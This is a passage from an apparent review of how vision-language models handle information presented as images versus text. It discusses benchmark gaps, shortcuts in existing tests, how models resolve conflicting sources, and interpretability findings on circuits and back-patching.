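In music, the problem may be that the images are hard to read. The pieces are 24 to 48 measures long, and the settings list an image size of 600 × 600 pixels. If four measures fit on a line, 48 measures fill 12 lines, which leaves about 50 pixels of height per line, including spacing. No model scored above 41% on the sheet music, where guessing would give 25%. Musicians might struggle too, and testing some on the same images would show how much of the gap is due to the models.

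Tang and colleagues checked whether the pictures' appearance affects accuracy. Changing the resolution moved accuracy by at most 1.6 points, removing colour by at most 3.1, and turning molecules upside down by at most 1.9. But they ran these checks only on Qwen2.5-VL models, and they changed the resolution only of chess diagrams, which are easy to read at small sizes, so the result can't be assumed to hold for sheet music.

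The diagram and the text also don't contain exactly the same information. A full FEN code records whether each side may still castle (a special move of king and rook), which a board diagram can't show. Tang and colleagues say this affects very few questions. Legibility is probably a much bigger problem.

### Giving the model both versions

*Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that giving a model both the text and image versions of a problem often hurts its performance, which should not happen if the model can use whichever version suits it better. The paper's test, CrossMath, consists of 250 number puzzles laid out like crosswords, with equations running across and down. A row might read 4 + ? = 9, and the missing 5 might also begin a column that reads ? × 3 = ?. The first blank takes one step of reasoning, or "hop", and the blank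 at the bottom of the column takes two.

Each puzzle comes as an image, as a typed table, and as both together. People checked by hand that the image and the table matched. Qwen3.5-Plus scored as follows:

| Input | Blanks filled correctly | Whole puzzles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 97.3% | 92.8% |
| Image only | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Table and image | 85.2% | 74.8% |

The gap between table and image is 62 points when each blank is scored separately and 80 when a puzzle counts only if every blank is correct. By either measure, adding an image with no new information made the model worse, lowering its score on whole puzzles by 18 points. Qwen3.6-Plus did best with both inputs, solving 79.6% of puzzles. *A failure of Imagination* describes a similar result from another test, MentisOculi, in which models did worse on RushHour, a sliding-block puzzle, when they had visual context.

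All the models in CrossMath come from the Qwen family, though, and SEAM's results are more mixed. SEAM also tests models with the notation and the drawing together. Compared with text alone, this lowered the scores of 11 models and raised those of 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 66.5% to 51.4%, while GPT-5 rose from 80.4% to 85.7%.

Most of GPT-5's gain came from graph theory, where it scored 79.1% from the matrix, 68.4% from the drawing and 99.9% from both. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano made almost the same jump, to about 99%. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 97.4% from the matrix alone, so the matrix wasn't missing anything important. Perhaps the drawing cleared up a misunderstanding of the notation, such as which way the connections run. Separate scores for the four graph tasks would help test this.

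#### Why the CrossMath images are so hard

Xu and colleagues argue that misreading is not the main cause. The models made few errors when asked to convert the images into tables. They also reason that misreading would affect easy and hard blanks alike, but accuracy fell as the number of hops increased. Working from the image, Qwen3.5-27B correctly filled 42.3% of one-hop blanks and 5.9% of those needing four or more hops.

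The second argument doesn't work, because reading errors accumulate. Suppose a model reads each number it needs correctly with probability *q* and makes no other mistakes. A one-hop answer depends on two given numbers, and each further hop usually adds at least one more, so

accuracy after *k* hops ≈ *q*^(*k* + 1)

The 42.3% accuracy at one hop implies *q* = 0.65, which predicts an accuracy of 0.65⁵, or about 12%, at four hops. Misreading alone could therefore cause much of the decline.

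The transcription result is better evidence, since a model that misread a third of the numbers would produce tables full of errors. But as with rendered text, a model may read less carefully while solving than while copying, so a better test would be to have it solve the puzzle from its own table. Xu and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped when they removed the borders around the cells, which suggests that the models struggle to tell which numbers belong to the same equation, even if they can read every digit.

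Some failures may occur because a model never reaches an answer, rather than because it misreads the problem or miscalculates. Xu and colleagues observed small models repeating themselves until they hit the length limit. The sample test command in their released code, *CrossMath* (2026), cuts off each answer at 16,384 tokens. If images make such loops more common, part of the gap consists of missing answers.

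### Pictures in place of nouns

TokenSwap-Bench, by Hua and colleagues, uses less specialized material than chess diagrams and number grids. It takes general-knowledge questions from MMLU and replaces some of the words with ordinary pictures, leaving the rest typed. In one question, pictures replace words including "cards", "aces" and "gas tank". Eleven of the 42 models answered that question correctly when it was fully typed but incorrectly when it included the pictures.

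The researchers used Gemini-2.0-Flash to build the test in four steps:

1. It picked out words and phrases that a picture could show, mostly concrete nouns, and a Gemini image generator drew each one.
2. It judged whether each picture could replace its word without changing the meaning of the sentence.
3. It answered the question in typed form, then again with the chosen words deleted. The researchers kept the question only if the first answer was right and the second wrong.
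4. It wrote a caption for each picture and answered a typed version with the captions in place of the original words. The researchers kept the question only if this answer was right too.

The result is 1,516 questions containing 6,946 pictures, or 4.58 per question. All 42 models did worse with the pictures, with drops of 4.2 to 47.4 points and an average of 19.6.

| Model | Typed | With pictures | Gap (points) |
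|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 92.6% | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.2% | 88.7% | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.2% | 57.1% | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 69.3% | 22.0 |
| LLaVA-OV-72B | 90.9% | 45.1% | 45.8 |
| InternVL2-8B | 76.7% | 29.4% | 47.4 |

Gemini-3-Flash had the smallest gap, partly because it did worse than its rivals on the typed questions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered more of the picture questions correctly than Gemini-3-Flash. Models trained to reason at length had smaller gaps on average.

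InternVL2-1B scored lowest, at 18.4% with pictures, clearly below the 25% expected from guessing. It may have failed to name an option in some answers. Or, as with B-Clean, the filtering may have favoured questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, since the third step kept only those that Gemini got wrong when the key words were missing.

#### Blank images and pictures of words

Pictures make the input longer, which could lower accuracy by itself. To test this, Hua and colleagues restored the typed words and added pure white images of the same size at the start of each question. Across nine models, accuracy stayed within about 1 point of the text-only score, so the added length explains almost none of the drop in accuracy when pictures replace words.

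In a second control, they replaced the picture of the thing with a picture of the word itself. This also tests whether images in the middle of a sentence disrupt the model's reading, which the white images couldn't test because they all came first.

| Model | Typed word | Picture of the word | Picture of the thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
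| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

In seven of the nine models, replacing words with images of the same written words lowered scores by 0.4 to 7 points, and 72% to 95% of the full gap appeared only when the images showed the things the words named. The exceptions were LLaVA-OV-7B and the small InternVL3-1B, where nearly all of the gap appeared as soon as the words became images. Those two models may be unable to follow a sentence interrupted by images, whatever the images show.

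*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) found a similar contrast with much simpler pictures. It asked Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to copy out which cells were filled in 15 grids of 15 × 15 cells. Each grid appeared as an image in two versions, one with typed characters marking the cells and the other with black squares for the filled cells. Claude and ChatGPT got about 91% of cells right with characters, while all three models got only 60% to 73% right with squares. Since between 58% and 89% of the cells in each grid were empty, a model could reach such a score by calling nearly every cell empty. The F1 score, which rewards finding the filled cells without marking empty ones as filled, was 34 to 54 points lower for squares.

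The size of the gap also depends partly on how good the pictures are. For 376 questions, Hua and colleagues had both generated pictures and pictures found on the web. Accuracy was 4.6 points higher with the generated pictures, which usually show the object without distracting surroundings.

*GSM8K-V* (2025) presents whole grade-school maths problems as pictures. Twenty of its 24 models scored above 90% on the text versions, but accuracy fell sharply on the pictures. A model has to both identify the objects and find the quantities in the scenes, so the study doesn't show which of the two causes the drop.

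### Does the picture mean the same as the word?

A picture of the word "card" preserves the word, but a picture of a card could equally mean "ace", "playing card" or "gambling", and a model that names the object correctly may still choose the wrong meaning for the sentence. Part of the gap between pictures of words and pictures of things could therefore come from lost information. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that perfect equivalence is impossible, and aim for pictures whose meaning a model can recover.

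#### A filter that favours text

Every question had to be one that Gemini answered correctly in typed form, with no such requirement for the picture version. This biases the comparison towards text. For example, a model with no real gap might always get 65 of 100 questions right and 5 wrong, and have an even chance on the other 30 in either version, so it scores about 80 on both. Keeping only the 80 questions it got right in text makes its text score 100% by definition. With pictures, it gets 65 plus half of the remaining 15, which is 72.5 out of 80, or 91%, so the filter alone creates a 9-point gap.

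Hua and colleagues left Gemini-2.0-Flash out of the results, which removes the most extreme case of the bias. The bias affects other models to the extent that their answers to typed questions resemble Gemini's more than their answers to images do. SEAM gives some reason to expect this, because Tang and colleagues found that leading models from different companies gave the same answer to 64% to 75% of the typed questions and agreed much less on the images. Higher accuracy on text explains some of that agreement, so the size of the bias is unknown.

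As a check, Hua and colleagues rebuilt the test with GPT-5-mini doing the filtering in the last two steps, then retested nine models on the 1,390 questions that remained. The order of the models, from smallest gap to largest, stayed the same, so the ranking doesn't depend on Gemini's particular strengths in those two steps.

The rebuild can't show whether the filter inflates the gap, because GPT-5-mini also had to get the typed version right. The rebuild also left the first two steps unchanged, so Gemini had still chosen the words and approved the pictures. Eight of the nine gaps grew, and the average across all nine models rose by about 2 points. Gemini-3-Flash's gap grew from 4.2 to 7.7 points, and the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank to 0.4 points, or about six questions. A fairer filter would treat the two versions alike, for instance by having people choose the questions without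 regard to any model's answers.

#### How many questions survive the swap?

Two people, one of them an author of the paper, looked at 213 of the pictures and chose the intended concept from four options. They got 92.0% and 89.2% right.

Those figures are for single pictures, and most questions contain several. If every picture has the same chance *p* of being clear, and errors are independent, then a question with *n* pictures is fully clear with probability *pⁿ*. With 4.58 pictures per question,

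0.920^4.58 ≈ 68% and 0.892^4.58 ≈ 59%

On this estimate, a third or more of the questions contain at least one picture that a person would misidentify.

Even this estimate is probably too high, because the annotators chose from four options and the models get no such list. The wrong options were often easy to rule out, such as "computers" when the answer was "doubly linked list". If the annotators guessed at random whenever they didn't recognize a picture, they recognized about 89% and 86%, and the share of fully clear questions falls to roughly 60% and 49%. Hua and colleagues call the annotators' accuracy a conservative measure, but easy options inflate it.

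Other limits work in the opposite direction. The errors clustered in subjects such as virology and chemistry, which left more of the other questions intact. The number of pictures per question also varies, and a question with one or two is much more likely to be clear than the average suggests. The annotators saw each picture without its surrounding sentence, which would often have made the meaning clear. Many pictures can also be misread without changing the answer. For example, a problem about the weights of books on a shelf has the same answer if the shelf is mistaken for a cupboard. The gap grew only from 13.5 points in questions with one picture to around 20 in those with more, far less than it would if every picture carried equal risk.

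The annotators' errors often came from the pictures themselves. One annotator made 17 errors and the other made 23, but they gave different answers for only 14 pictures, so both must have misread at least 13 of the same pictures. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about two.

Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 92.6% of the questions with pictures, so nearly all of them contain enough for a capable reader to find the answer. Meaning lost in replacing words with pictures could explain all of a 5-point gap, but it can't easily explain a gap of 30 or 40 points, although an ambiguous picture may hurt a weak model more than a strong one. To measure this loss, Hua and colleagues would need people to answer complete questions in both forms, since any drop in their scores would come from the swap itself.

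### Why the two tests disagree

Hua and colleagues compared eight models on SEAM and TokenSwap-Bench and found almost no correlation (−0.028) between the models' text-image gaps on the two tests. Accuracy was strongly correlated, at 0.81 for text and 0.91 for images. If each model had a general weakness with images, models with large gaps on one test should also have large gaps on the other.

| Model | SEAM gap (points) | TokenSwap-Bench gap (points) |
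|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.4 | 28.8 |
| InternVL3-78B | 9.8 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.2 | 17.8 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 3.4 | 32.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 2.5 | 27.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | −1.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −4.7 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 (not among the eight) | 17.2 | 9.6 |

Eight models are too few to establish that the gaps are unrelated. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.7 to 0.7. The correlation is −0.59 without Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.32 without InternVL2.5-8B, and −0.32 if GPT-5, which also has scores on both tests, is added to the eight.

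The difficulty of the typed questions probably explains some of the mismatch. InternVL2.5-8B scored only 32.4% on SEAM's text, so its score had very little room to fall when images replaced the text. On TokenSwap-Bench, it scored 75.6% on the typed questions, and that score fell by half with images. The tests also require different skills, since finding the paths in a tangle of lines has little in common with recognizing a gas tank.

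When two tests require the same skill, models with a larger gap on one tend to have a larger gap on the other. Hua and colleagues also replaced words with pictures in 73 grade-school maths problems, and nine models' gaps on these problems correlated at 0.98 with their gaps on the MMLU questions. However, they reused pictures from the main test and chose models ranging from very weak to very strong, and both choices would raise the correlation.

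The evidence supports describing separate gaps, such as in naming pictured objects or in reading diagrams, more than a single text-image gap that is consistent across tests for a given model. Of the nine models in the table, GPT-5 has the smallest gap on TokenSwap-Bench and the largest on SEAM.

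## Questions that need both sources, and questions where they conflict

A small text-image gap doesn't prove integration, because most matched pairs never require a model to combine text and image.

Some questions can only be answered by combining the image and the text. For example, a photograph of a station's departure board lists the York train at platform 7 and the Leeds train at platform 4, and the accompanying text reads "Maya is travelling to York." The question asks which platform she needs, with options 2, 4, 7 and 9. The board alone narrows the answer to 4 or 7, and the sentence alone rules out none of the options. A model could read every board and sentence perfectly and still answer platform 4 if it failed to combine them. If it ignored the sentence and picked at random from the platforms on the board, it would score 50% on such questions, compared with 25% for guessing among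 all four options.

Low accuracy on the split version shows that combining the sources is the problem only if the model does well both when the two facts are typed and when they are both in the picture. *CrossModalQA* (2026) offers 1,863 more natural questions that link facts in text and images. In one type, the model identifies the subject of the question from written facts, then looks for a detail such as colour or shape in a picture of it.

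### What existing tests reward

*Multi-Modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores on 23 benchmarks depend on the image, the question and their interaction. Models received each item in four forms: intact, with an image from another item, with a question from another item, and with both swapped. Any answer options stayed the same in all four. The Mirage study withheld images, whereas a swapped image still gives the model normal-looking input. The main results are majority votes of three Cambrian-1 models from 2024, with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

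The four scores give a rough estimate of how much accuracy depends on having both sources:

joint part = intact − right question only − right image only + both swapped

This is the intact score's lead over the fully swapped score, minus the lead that each source earns by itself.

| Benchmark | Intact | Right question only | Right image only | Both swapped | Joint part (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
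| ChartQA (charts) | 75% | 11% | 11% | 0% | 53 |
| COCO (objects in photos) | 80% | 26% | 28% | 26% | 52 |
| POPE (is an object present?) | 90% | 56% | 50% | 50% | 34 |
| MMStar (hand-picked image questions) | 50% | 23% | 34% | 24% | 17 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 77% | 61% | 30% | 26% | 12 |
| MMBench, English (general) | 84% | 37% | 72% | 31% | 6 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 45% | 38% | 31% | 27% | 3 |

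Madaan and colleagues classed only four of the 23 benchmarks as needing both the text and the image: POPE, COCO, MME and V*. They also found that many benchmarks built to prevent answers from text alone now let models score well from the image alone. In the most extreme case, MMBench, models scored 72% with the right image and an unrelated question. MMStar's designers removed text shortcuts, but the right image by itself still adds 10 points.

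The effect is much weaker for some other benchmarks on their list. On MMMU-Pro, the right image adds only 4 points over the fully swapped version. ChartQA is also on the list, although models lose most of their accuracy on it when either source is wrong.

"Image alone" is also a misleading name for a condition that keeps the answer options. In one example, the picture shows two creatures, the options are competitive, parasitic, symbiotic and predatory, and the swapped question asks where a giraffe is. The options make the original question obvious, and a model that picks "symbiotic" has matched text to a picture. Madaan and colleagues also asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about the air temperature on a cold day, with tastes and "none" as the options. Both remarked that the question didn't belong, but they chose "sour" to fit the picture when they should have chosen "none". *Jako Tako or Fluent?*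 (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, removes the question entirely but also keeps the options.

The treatment of the options probably explains why another study reached nearly the opposite conclusion about MMBench. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, split the information that determines a model's answer into four parts:

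total = shared by both sources + image only + text only + joint

The joint part, or synergy, is information that appears only when the model has both sources. Across 26 open models, the joint part was large on MMBench and POPE, and models with a larger joint part tended to be more accurate (rank correlations of about 0.75). This correlation was weaker on Reefknot and the medical test PMC-VQA, where models relied more on the text. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) found a similar division with 20 models and six benchmarks.

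Xiu and colleagues measured what the image contributes by itself by replacing all the text input with noise, which would remove the answer options along with the question. Their method would then count matching a picture to the options as joint use, whereas Madaan and colleagues count it as use of the image alone. Both results can be right, and together they suggest that MMBench requires models to match pictures to options but often not to read the question. The information measure also uses only the model's answers, whether right or wrong, so a large joint part doesn't mean that the model combined the sources correctly.

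Averages can also hide shortcuts. On COCO, models given the wrong image average 26%, the same as when both sources are swapped, which suggests that the questions need both. But with the wrong image, they score 54% on questions about relative location. On counting questions, they score only 4%, compared with 22% when both sources are swapped. They may be counting the objects in the wrong image, which would be a sign that they do use the image.

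Madaan and colleagues ask whether newer models improve only by getting better at using one source. Their MMStar results suggest otherwise. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 64%, compared with 46% for the 8-billion-parameter Cambrian-1, yet the two scored almost the same with only the right image (35% and 34%).

The sources a question requires can also differ from those a model uses. In an example from *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026), a person needs to see a sidewalk to say what colour it is, but a model can guess grey. To separate what questions require from what models use, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues collected human labels for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The labels record whether a person can find the answer from the image, from the text, from either one, or only by using both.

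### Six ways to distribute the facts

In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built puzzles in which they controlled where each fact appeared. A typical puzzle gives the fact "Erin is friendly" and the rule that friendly people are purple, and the model must choose "Erin is purple" from four options. The rules are always typed, but a fact can be a typed sentence, a simple labelled diagram or a spoken recording. They tested four small open models that accept text, images and audio, with 1,000 puzzles per condition.

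| Pattern | What the three sources contain | Text only | All three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | Different facts, each sufficient | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Equivalence | The same sufficient fact | 96.4% | 90.7% |
| Entailment | Successive links in a chain | 96.0% | 83.2% |
| Independence | One sufficient fact, the rest irrelevant | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Complementary | Three facts, all needed | 94.6% | 52.0% |
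| Contradictory | Facts that lead to different answers | – | – |

The figures are averages over the four models, and the entailment result is for chains whose last step is in the text. Extra sources helped only when each provided a separate way to reach the answer, and the gain over text alone was 1.7 points. Repeating a fact from the text in a picture and a recording lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

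A check on IsoBench, which presents mathematical expressions, graphs and board positions as text and as images, gave a similar result without audio. The models averaged 66.2% with text, 58.7% with images and 63.6% with both. CrossMath showed a much larger loss from adding a redundant image.

The entailment puzzles don't require a model to chain facts across sources, although Wang and colleagues interpret the result as a failure to do so. In their example, the three sources state that Erin is bouncy, bright and friendly, and the rules lead from bouncy to bright, from bright to friendly, and from friendly to purple. The fact that Erin is friendly gives the answer in one step, and it is the only fact in the text-only version. The 12.8-point drop therefore shows that related but unnecessary facts can distract a model.

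#### When all three facts are needed

The complementary pattern directly tests whether a model can combine the two sources. For example, under one rule a person might count as clean if they are friendly, purple and red, while other rules cover people with only two of those qualities. A model that overlooks one source will tend to choose a particular wrong answer.

Some loss is to be expected, because the model now has to read a diagram and understand a recording as well as read a sentence. Suppose it recovers each fact from a given source with probability *q* and makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy with all three facts in that source is then *q*³. With one fact in each source, its accuracy should be

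*q*(image) × *q*(audio) × *q*(text) = ∛(image score × audio score × text score)

| Model | Image only | Audio only | Text only | Expected when split | Actual when split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 50.5% | 59.4% | 87.7% | 64% | 30.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 74.8% | 89.3% | 92.4% | 85% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 87.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95% | 49.9% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 80.0% | 82.2% | 99.6% | 87% | 79.1% |

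Three of the models fall 34 to 45 points short of what their reading ability predicts, and Phi-4 only about 8. This prediction ignores lucky guesses and assumes independent errors, but neither is likely to account for a shortfall of 45 points. Qwen2.5-Omni provides the study's clearest evidence that a model can handle each source well and still fail to combine them. It solves nearly all the puzzles when the facts are in text or audio alone, but half when the facts are split between the two.

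The evidence is less direct for vision-language models in general. Every split puzzle included audio, so the study doesn't show how the models would do with one fact in a picture and another in a sentence. The models are also small, and even so, Phi-4 avoided most of the loss.

#### Failures that persist in text

Models can struggle to combine facts even when all the facts come from one kind of input. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models a grid of cards, each describing an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatibility with other items, and asked them to choose a set of items that met every requirement. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, but chose a valid set from eight cards only 19.75% of the time. When the same facts were typed, it still chose a valid set only 33.5% of the time.

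For Gemma-3-27B, pictures account for about 14 points of the difficulty, and most of the remaining difficulty persists without them. If this task were split across sources, scores would probably be too low to show much about how well models combine them. The puzzles in *Compose and Fuse* test this better because the models solve 94.6% of them when all the facts are typed.

### Which source models follow

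Researchers have more often studied what models do when the image and text contradict each other. *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, *Findings* of ACL, 2025) surveys earlier work and concludes that models often fail to use both sources and that text usually dominates. In one study it cites, hiding the text sharply reduced the performance of models following directions through a scene, but hiding all the visual input did not. In another, models asked to count objects answered "two" 51% of the time.

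The survey names skewed training data, model design and imprecise training labels as causes, along with tasks that need only one source. Much of its evidence comes from models that predate current chatbots.

Later experiments suggest that models do not generally favour text over images. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired images with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and told models whether to report the content of the image or of the caption. Models often reported the other one, and some favoured the image while others favoured the caption.

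A single model can switch from following the text to following the image as problems get harder. Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?* describes tests of six models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, on five sets of contradictory text-image pairs. When an equation and its graph had different roots, models followed the equation if it was linear but tended to follow the graph if it was a cubic or quartic. With networks of points and lines, they followed the text when there were fewer than ten lines and almost always followed the image when there were 32 or more. Models also tended to follow the image on tasks where they did badly with text alone.

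Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, made one source harder to read while leaving the other clean, either by blurring images and adding noise or by garbling characters in the text. One test paired a picture of one arithmetic problem with the text of another, and five of six open models shifted more when the text was degraded than when the picture was. The other test paired 229 charts with written reports that gave different answers, and all six models shifted more when the chart was degraded. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash showed the same pattern with charts, and GPT-5.6-Luna also shifted more on arithmetic when the text was degraded.

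The reversal may partly reflect how much each model used the picture. Several models already favoured the text on clean arithmetic problems, and blurring a picture that a model barely uses can't change much. The tests also differ in that the arithmetic sources contain unrelated problems, while the chart and report address the same question and the report states its answer outright. Replacing the charts with pictures of tables didn't remove the effect, so bars and axes aren't the cause.

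#### Strong evidence or a strong preference

A model may follow the text because the text is clearer or because the model gives text more weight. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated the two using 2,765 contradictory pairs and four open models. They measured how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other when it had only the text, only the image, neither, or both. They then fitted this formula:

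preference = prior + *w*(text) × text evidence + *w*(image) × image evidence

Positive values favour the text's answer and negative values the image's. The prior is the model's leaning given only the question. The evidence from a source is how far that source, by itself, moves the model from its prior. The two weights are the only fitted numbers.

The researchers fitted the weights on cases where they degraded at most one source, then predicted preferences where they degraded both. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three models and 69% for Gemma 3. A rule that follows only the more convincing source did much worse, so both sources influence the models' answers.

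On clean inputs, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, which is unsurprising because the passages state their answers. Yet Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave more weight to images. On scanned documents, Qwen3.5-4B's text weight was 0.66 times its image weight, and the text evidence was 1.44 times as strong as the image evidence. The text's overall influence was therefore 0.66 × 1.44 = 0.95 times the image's, and the model slightly favoured the image. On photos of real-world scenes, the ratio of text weight to image weight was nearly the same, but the text evidence was 2.88 times as strong. The text's influence was therefore 1.94 times the image's, and the model followed the text.

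This may explain an earlier report that models have "blind faith in text", since a model can give images more weight and still usually follow the text. The shift towards graphs that Megagon Labs describes could come either from weaker text evidence, because a long equation is hard to solve, or from a change in how much weight the model gives each source. Measuring the evidence from each source at every level of difficulty would show which.

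Relying heavily on one source can also be sensible. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gave six open models an image and a text that indicated slightly different numbers. For the smallest average error, the weight on the image should be

ideal image weight = (text error)² / ((image error)² + (text error)²)

If a model's typical error is three times as large from images as from text, the ideal weight on the image is 1 / (9 + 1), or 0.1. In one condition, the ideal image weights were 0.02 to 0.20 and the models' actual weights were 0.00 to 0.07. The models underused the image, but ideal weighting would also have relied mostly on the text.

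### Why following one source doesn't measure integration

Weighing two sources against each other is different from combining them. Sim and colleagues describe a strict definition in which image and text interact only if the model's output can't be written as the sum of an image score and a text score. By that definition, the conflict results show almost no interaction. When Barua and colleagues added an interaction term to their formula, it explained at most 0.1 percentage points more of the variation.

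No such sum can solve the departure-board problem. Suppose there is a second board with the platforms reversed, so York is at 4 and Leeds at 7. Let a positive total mean platform 7 and a negative total mean platform 4. The correct answers then require

- board 1 + York > 0
- board 2 + Leeds > 0
- board 1 + Leeds < 0
- board 2 + York < 0

The first two lines add up to a positive total, and the last two add up to a negative one. But both totals contain the same four scores, so they must be equal, which is impossible. The model has to use the destination to select the relevant part of the board.

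The models in the conflict study may be able to do more than add. Their task never required more than that, and neither answer was correct, so a model couldn't show that it had combined the sources well.

*Compose and Fuse* tested the same models on both kinds of question. How often a model followed the text when sources conflicted was a poor predictor of how well it combined facts from different sources. When the sources conflicted, MiniCPM-o followed the text 49.0% of the time and Phi-4 46.1%. When the models needed a fact from every source, MiniCPM-o scored 48.8% and Phi-4 79.1%.

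Conflicting sources can test integration if the model is asked whether they agree, because it can't answer from either source alone. Megagon Labs reports that GPT-4o detected 87.3% of mismatches between a function's formula and its graph when asked directly. The test would also need pairs that match, since a model that always reported a mismatch would otherwise score 100%.

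## What happens inside the model

Tests of a model's answers can measure a text-image gap, but they can't show where in the network it arises. The three main methods for looking inside are circuit analysis, probing and patching. A circuit is the set of components that carries out a particular task. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as the object in a picture, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Patching means copying activity from one place in a network to another, or from one run to another, and seeing whether the answer changes. Because patching changes the activity directly, it can show that the activity affects the answer.

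All three methods require access to the network's internals, so the results come from open models, mostly with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the largest commercial models work the same way.

### Different components for the same task

Nikankin and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B five tasks, each in a text version and an image version. The models had to count objects, solve two-number sums, name an object's colour given its position in a row, recall a fact about a person or landmark, and judge whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral.

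The researchers found the circuit for each version in three steps:

1. They paired each prompt with another that had a different answer.
2. For each component, they estimated how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the component's activity came from the other prompt. Testing every component directly would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes.
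3. They kept the highest-scoring components, using the smallest set that reproduced more than 80% of the full model's preference for the right answer.

The text circuits contained 7% of the model's components on average, and the picture circuits 15%. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of components the two circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them, then adjusted the result so that random circuits of the same size would score 0%. The average overlap was 18%. It was close to zero where the model processes the picture or the typed list, 12% where it processes the question, and 38% at the last position, where it produces the answer. The low overlap for the question is surprising because its wording is the same in both versions.

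Different components can still do the same job, so the researchers swapped parts of the two circuits. Swapping the parts that process the question or produce the answer had little effect. When they swapped the parts that process the picture or list, the circuits did no better than with random components there. The main difference is therefore in how the models process the picture and the list, although this second swap was crude because image patches don't line up with words.

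Separate circuits don't by themselves explain the gap, because a different circuit isn't necessarily a worse one. Pixtral-12B's circuits for counting objects in pictures and in lists had almost no overlap in the parts that process the picture and the list, yet the model counted more accurately in pictures (66.1%) than in lists (49.3%).

### Copying late activity into early layers

The picture's vectors resemble those of the equivalent text mainly in later layers, after the model has passed the picture's information to the rest of the prompt. To make the text-like vectors available sooner, Nikankin and colleagues used back-patching, a technique that *Hopping Too Late* (2024) applied to text-only models. They ran the model on a question about a picture, recorded the picture's vectors in a late layer, then ran the model again with those vectors inserted into an earlier layer.

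Without any training, this raised accuracy on picture questions by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the text-image gap. The benefit varied greatly by task:

| Task | Model | Text | Image | Gain from back-patching (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.5% | 68.1% | 0.3 |
| | Pixtral-12B | 83.4% | 45.0% | 2.4 |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 80.7% | 66.5% | 1.8 |
| Judging the mood | Qwen2-VL-7B | 97.4% | 92.6% | 2.1 |
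| | Pixtral-12B | 98.3% | 69.7% | 17.8 |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 98.7% | 92.6% | 5.5 |

Pixtral's gain in judging mood accounts for about a quarter of the total gain over all 15 combinations of model and task. For factual recall, back-patching closed only 6% to 13% of the gap.

The gains may also be somewhat inflated because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best pair for each combination. As a control for the extra computation, they back-patched typed questions too, and the gain was smaller than for pictures in about 79% of cases. But in five of the 15 combinations, the model already answered more than 97% of the typed questions correctly, so it had little room to improve.

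Back-patching also helped on VQAv2, a standard test with questions about photos, where the three models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points. Repeating the patch several times usually lowered accuracy, perhaps because the vectors became too different from those the model processed in training.

### Recognizing an entity too late

Suppose a model sees a photo of the Perito Moreno Glacier and has to say which country it is in. It must first recognize the glacier, then recall that it is in Argentina. When the prompt gives the glacier's name as text, the early layers retrieve facts about it, and later layers pass those facts to the end of the prompt. When the glacier appears in a photo, the model may not recognize it until the middle layers. By then the layers that retrieve facts have already run, and the model can't run them again before producing its next token.

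This idea, the late-arrival hypothesis, resembles one that *Hopping Too Late* proposed for typed questions that require two facts, such as "Who was the mother of the inventor of the transistor?" If the model identifies the inventor in a late layer, it may have too few layers left to find the mother.

#### The loss with recognized entities

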